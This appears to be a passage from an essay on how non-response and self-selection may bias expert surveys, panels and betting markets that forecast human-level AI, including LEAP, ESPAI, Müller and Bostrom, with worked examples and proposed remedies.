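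We can still calculate the most that enthusiasts could have raised the average. Even if all of the 7.6% who had thought "a great deal" about the timing of HLMI had been certain that it would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower the average chance by that year from 50% to 46%, so this group can't explain most of the result.

The checks are much weaker at detecting missing sceptics. People who took the survey despite having thought little about the topic may differ from people who refused because they found it silly. In the 2023 survey, 492 people, about 15% of those who opened it, left without answering anything, so their forecasts are unknown. But they were less than 3% of the people with working addresses, so most of the uncertainty comes from those who never opened the survey.

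In 2024, AI Impacts offered a link where people who declined its survey could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. AI Impacts suggests that opinions might account for around 10% of non-response. But two in twelve is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%, and the twelve also chose whether to answer, so they may not represent everyone who declined.

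If these refusers are 10% of non-respondents, the effect is modest. If they would all give HLMI a 10% chance by 2047, and the other non-respondents agree with the respondents' 50%, the survey's average would be too high by 0.85 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.4 percentage points at 2023's response rate.

### Pressing people who refused

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what their non-respondents thought. They chose 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors. They pressed these 28 by personal email to take part, and three did.

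The two most-cited authors gave 50% dates that averaged 2025, 25 years before their group's median. The person from the philosophy conference gave a date decades after that group's median of 2048. The exact date is unclear because the published differences from the group's mean and median imply 2083 and 2103 respectively, so one of them must contain an error. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that the sample was tiny, and said they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

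Three replies can't support much more than that, and they came from the people who were easiest to persuade to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at the philosophy conference, wrote back: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." A second email is unlikely to win over someone who objects to the question itself, so the most sceptical people may be the least likely to answer a follow-up.

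### LEAP's panel

LEAP takes more of experts' time than ESPAI does. Its surveys are monthly, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on each one. Experts can earn about $167 per survey, or $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy.

Murphy and colleagues drew up a list of top-cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. They later expanded the list to 4,013 people, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. That is about 7%, assuming everyone on the list got an invitation. The rate was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. Invited experts also recommended 172 others, who had to meet requirements such as a minimum number of citations. Recommendations can help fill a panel, but people often recommend colleagues who think as they do.

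Two differences between the invited experts and those who answered the first survey stand out:

| | Invited | Answered | Answered, after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Has ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |

Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members worry about AI. Murphy and colleagues defined ties to the movement broadly enough to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. The top-lab figures support the suspicion that frontier-company researchers are also scarce in ESPAI, since they reached less than half of their proportional share even in a panel where they were specifically sought and well paid.

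Murphy and colleagues corrected for these differences with raking, a method from opinion polling. They reweighted people to match the invited group on one trait at a time, and repeated this until the panel roughly matched on all of them. The results hardly changed, which is some reassurance, but correcting a minority's share rarely has a large effect. If people with ties to Effective Altruism gave an event a 40% chance and everyone else gave it 25%, cutting the Effective Altruism share from 28% to 14% would lower the average by only about two points.

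Weighting also can't show whether the lab employees who joined think like those who declined. An employee who declined because they were busy training a new model, or bound by a strict confidentiality agreement, may know something that colleagues who answer the monthly surveys don't.

Drop-out can also change a panel's forecasts. The number of experts who completed LEAP's monthly survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% between the second and third. If completions kept falling by 4% a month, fewer than a fifth of the original number would remain after three years. The decline may well slow, and people who skip one survey may return for the next. But NIMLAS's *Attrition Research Review* (2026), from a project at the University of Michigan, links drop-out to frequent surveys, a heavy burden on participants and earlier non-response. LEAP's surveys are frequent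 and demanding.

Suppose half of a panel gives an event a 60% chance and half gives it 20%, for an average of 40%. If a third of the second group loses interest and leaves before the next wave, the average rises to 44%, although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing only people who answered both waves avoids this false trend, but the result describes only the people who stayed, such as the 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019.

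### Superforecasters

Non-response is hardly a problem for LEAP's superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues invited 67, and the panel has 60, or about 90%. Even if the average forecasts of those who joined and those who declined differed by ten points, the panel's average would be only one point away from the average for everyone invited.

Most superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% of IARPA's geopolitical tournament in some year. A tournament selects people for their knowledge and care, but also for habits that suit its questions. Suppose 70% of the questions in a tournament resolve as "no". Someone who answers 30% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.21, while someone who answers 60% every time gets 0.30 (lower is better). The tournament would therefore favor the first person, even though on a set of AI questions where 60% resolve as "yes", that person would score 0.33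 and the second 0.24.

Real superforecasters adjust their answers to each question, so the problem should be smaller for them. Still, their cautious forecasts about benchmarks in the XPT fit this pattern. A group selected for accuracy in a tournament on AI questions might forecast differently but would have its own habits. If the tournament took place during a few years of unusually fast progress, for example, the winners would include people who always expect fast progress.

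### People who choose their own questions

On a forecasting platform, people choose whether to take part and which questions to answer. The AI Digest's open survey works similarly. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* tells readers that every question is optional.

The topics also affect who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the previous year's survey as helping to track something like the worldview of the *AI 2027* scenario. People interested in that scenario are more likely to take the time to complete the survey, which may be why half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030.

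When people choose which questions to answer, each question's median describes a different group. If machine learning engineers answer a question about benchmarks and political scientists answer one about public concern, combining the two medians might produce a forecast of fast technical progress and little public reaction that no respondent holds. Organizers can check for this by comparing the answers of people who responded to both questions.

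A similar process probably affects Metaculus's long-running AI questions. Someone who thinks a question about general AI is hopeless can forecast elections instead. People who return often also have more influence, because recent answers count for more. They may be better informed, or just more excited about AI.

### When betting corrects selection and when it adds to it

A market doesn't need a representative group of traders. People who agree with the price have no reason to trade, so their absence does little harm. If the traders are too optimistic, a well-informed sceptic can profit by selling to them, and a few such sceptics with enough money can correct the price. An opinion survey can't be corrected this way, because each sceptic can add only one answer.

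This correction works best when anyone can trade and the contract pays out soon. Suppose half of the people interested in an AI milestone give it a 60% chance and half give it 20%. If they all have equal wealth and bet to maximize the expected logarithm of that wealth, a $1 contract on the milestone trades at 40 cents. If three quarters of the first group stay away because they expect money to matter little once AI reaches the milestone, the price falls to 28 cents.

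If optimists don't trade, a contract that pays $1 if an event happens might sell for only 28 cents. An outsider who believes the true chance is 40% could expect to profit by buying it if it paid out next year. If it paid out in ten years, she would do better to put the 28 cents in a bond at 5%, which would grow to 46 cents, more than the 40 cents she expects from the contract. The absence of optimists would therefore keep distorting the price unless the platform paid her enough interest.

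Betting on distant AI milestones can add a selection effect that an unpaid survey wouldn't have. Some people don't bet because they would have to wait too long for a payout, or because AI might change the value of money. Others have little to invest, or have employment contracts that forbid them to use what they know. Some of these people would answer a survey, especially an anonymous one.

The overall direction of this bias isn't clear. The price is lower because people who expect a catastrophe are missing from the market, but higher because sceptics who would rather own bonds are missing too. Scored polls avoid part of the problem because they don't tie up money or give richer people more influence. However, an outsider who joins a poll of 1,900 people can hardly move the median, even if she is sure it is wrong.

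### Remedies

Weighting takes little effort and is worth doing, and ESPAI's organizers could weight responses by region and employer. Weighting can correct only for traits that the organizers can observe in both respondents and non-respondents. It would also help to ask AI companies how many researchers they employ, since weighting can't account for people who aren't on the survey's list of published authors.

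AI Impacts has suggested paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. If the organizers choose those people at random, this would show what reluctant researchers think. Suppose 15% of people reply for $50 and give HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, while 40% of a random group reply for $500 and average 44%. The larger payment has brought in an extra 25% of the group. For the average to fall to 44%, those extra people must have averaged about 40%:

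(0.15 × 50% + 0.25 × 40.4%) ÷ 0.40 = 44%

If the 60% who still refused think like those extra people, the average for the whole field is about 42%, eight points below the ordinary survey's result. With 1,000 people in the random group, the test would cost about $200,000. That is a lot for one survey, but AI Impacts already spends around $100,000 on payments, and one good test could help researchers interpret every round. The test wouldn't reach people like Dreyfus, who might refuse to answer at any price.

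Following up a random sample of refusers costs less but can yield few replies. Müller and Bostrom got three from 28 people. Asking a single question by phone would probably get more replies than asking people again to complete the whole survey. AI Impacts could also compare people who answered at once with those who needed four reminders. If the late repliers expected HLMI later, that would suggest that people who never replied expect it later still, although the pattern might not extend to them.

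Fixed panels are better for measuring change, but they keep any bias from the original selection, and drop-out can add more. To check for this, a panel could recruit a new random group every year and compare its answers with those of long-standing members. The comparison would also show whether months of practice had changed how those members forecast.

Organizers can also publish bounds that show how wrong the result could be. For the 2023 survey, the average chance of HLMI by 2047 was 50% among the 15% who replied. The average for everyone invited depends on how far the others might differ from them:

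| Largest gap between respondents and non-respondents | Possible average for everyone invited |
|---|---|
| No gap | 50% |
| 10 points | 41.5% to 58.5% |
| 20 points | 33% to 67% |
| Any gap | 7.5% to 92.5% |

The range in the last row requires no assumptions about non-respondents, but it is too wide to be useful. The other rows depend on a judgment that readers can see and replace with their own. Around 2047, the averaged curve for HLMI rises by about one percentage point a year, so a ten-point gap between respondents and non-respondents, in either direction, could move the 50% date by eight or nine years. That is far more than the ten months from the correction for Asia.

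Changes between survey rounds are more reliable than the dates, because a constant bias cancels out. If the gap between respondents and non-respondents had stayed at ten points, the fall in the response rate from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 would have added only half a point to the error. For this bias to explain the whole five-year shift in the HLMI date between those rounds, the gap would have had to change by five to six points.
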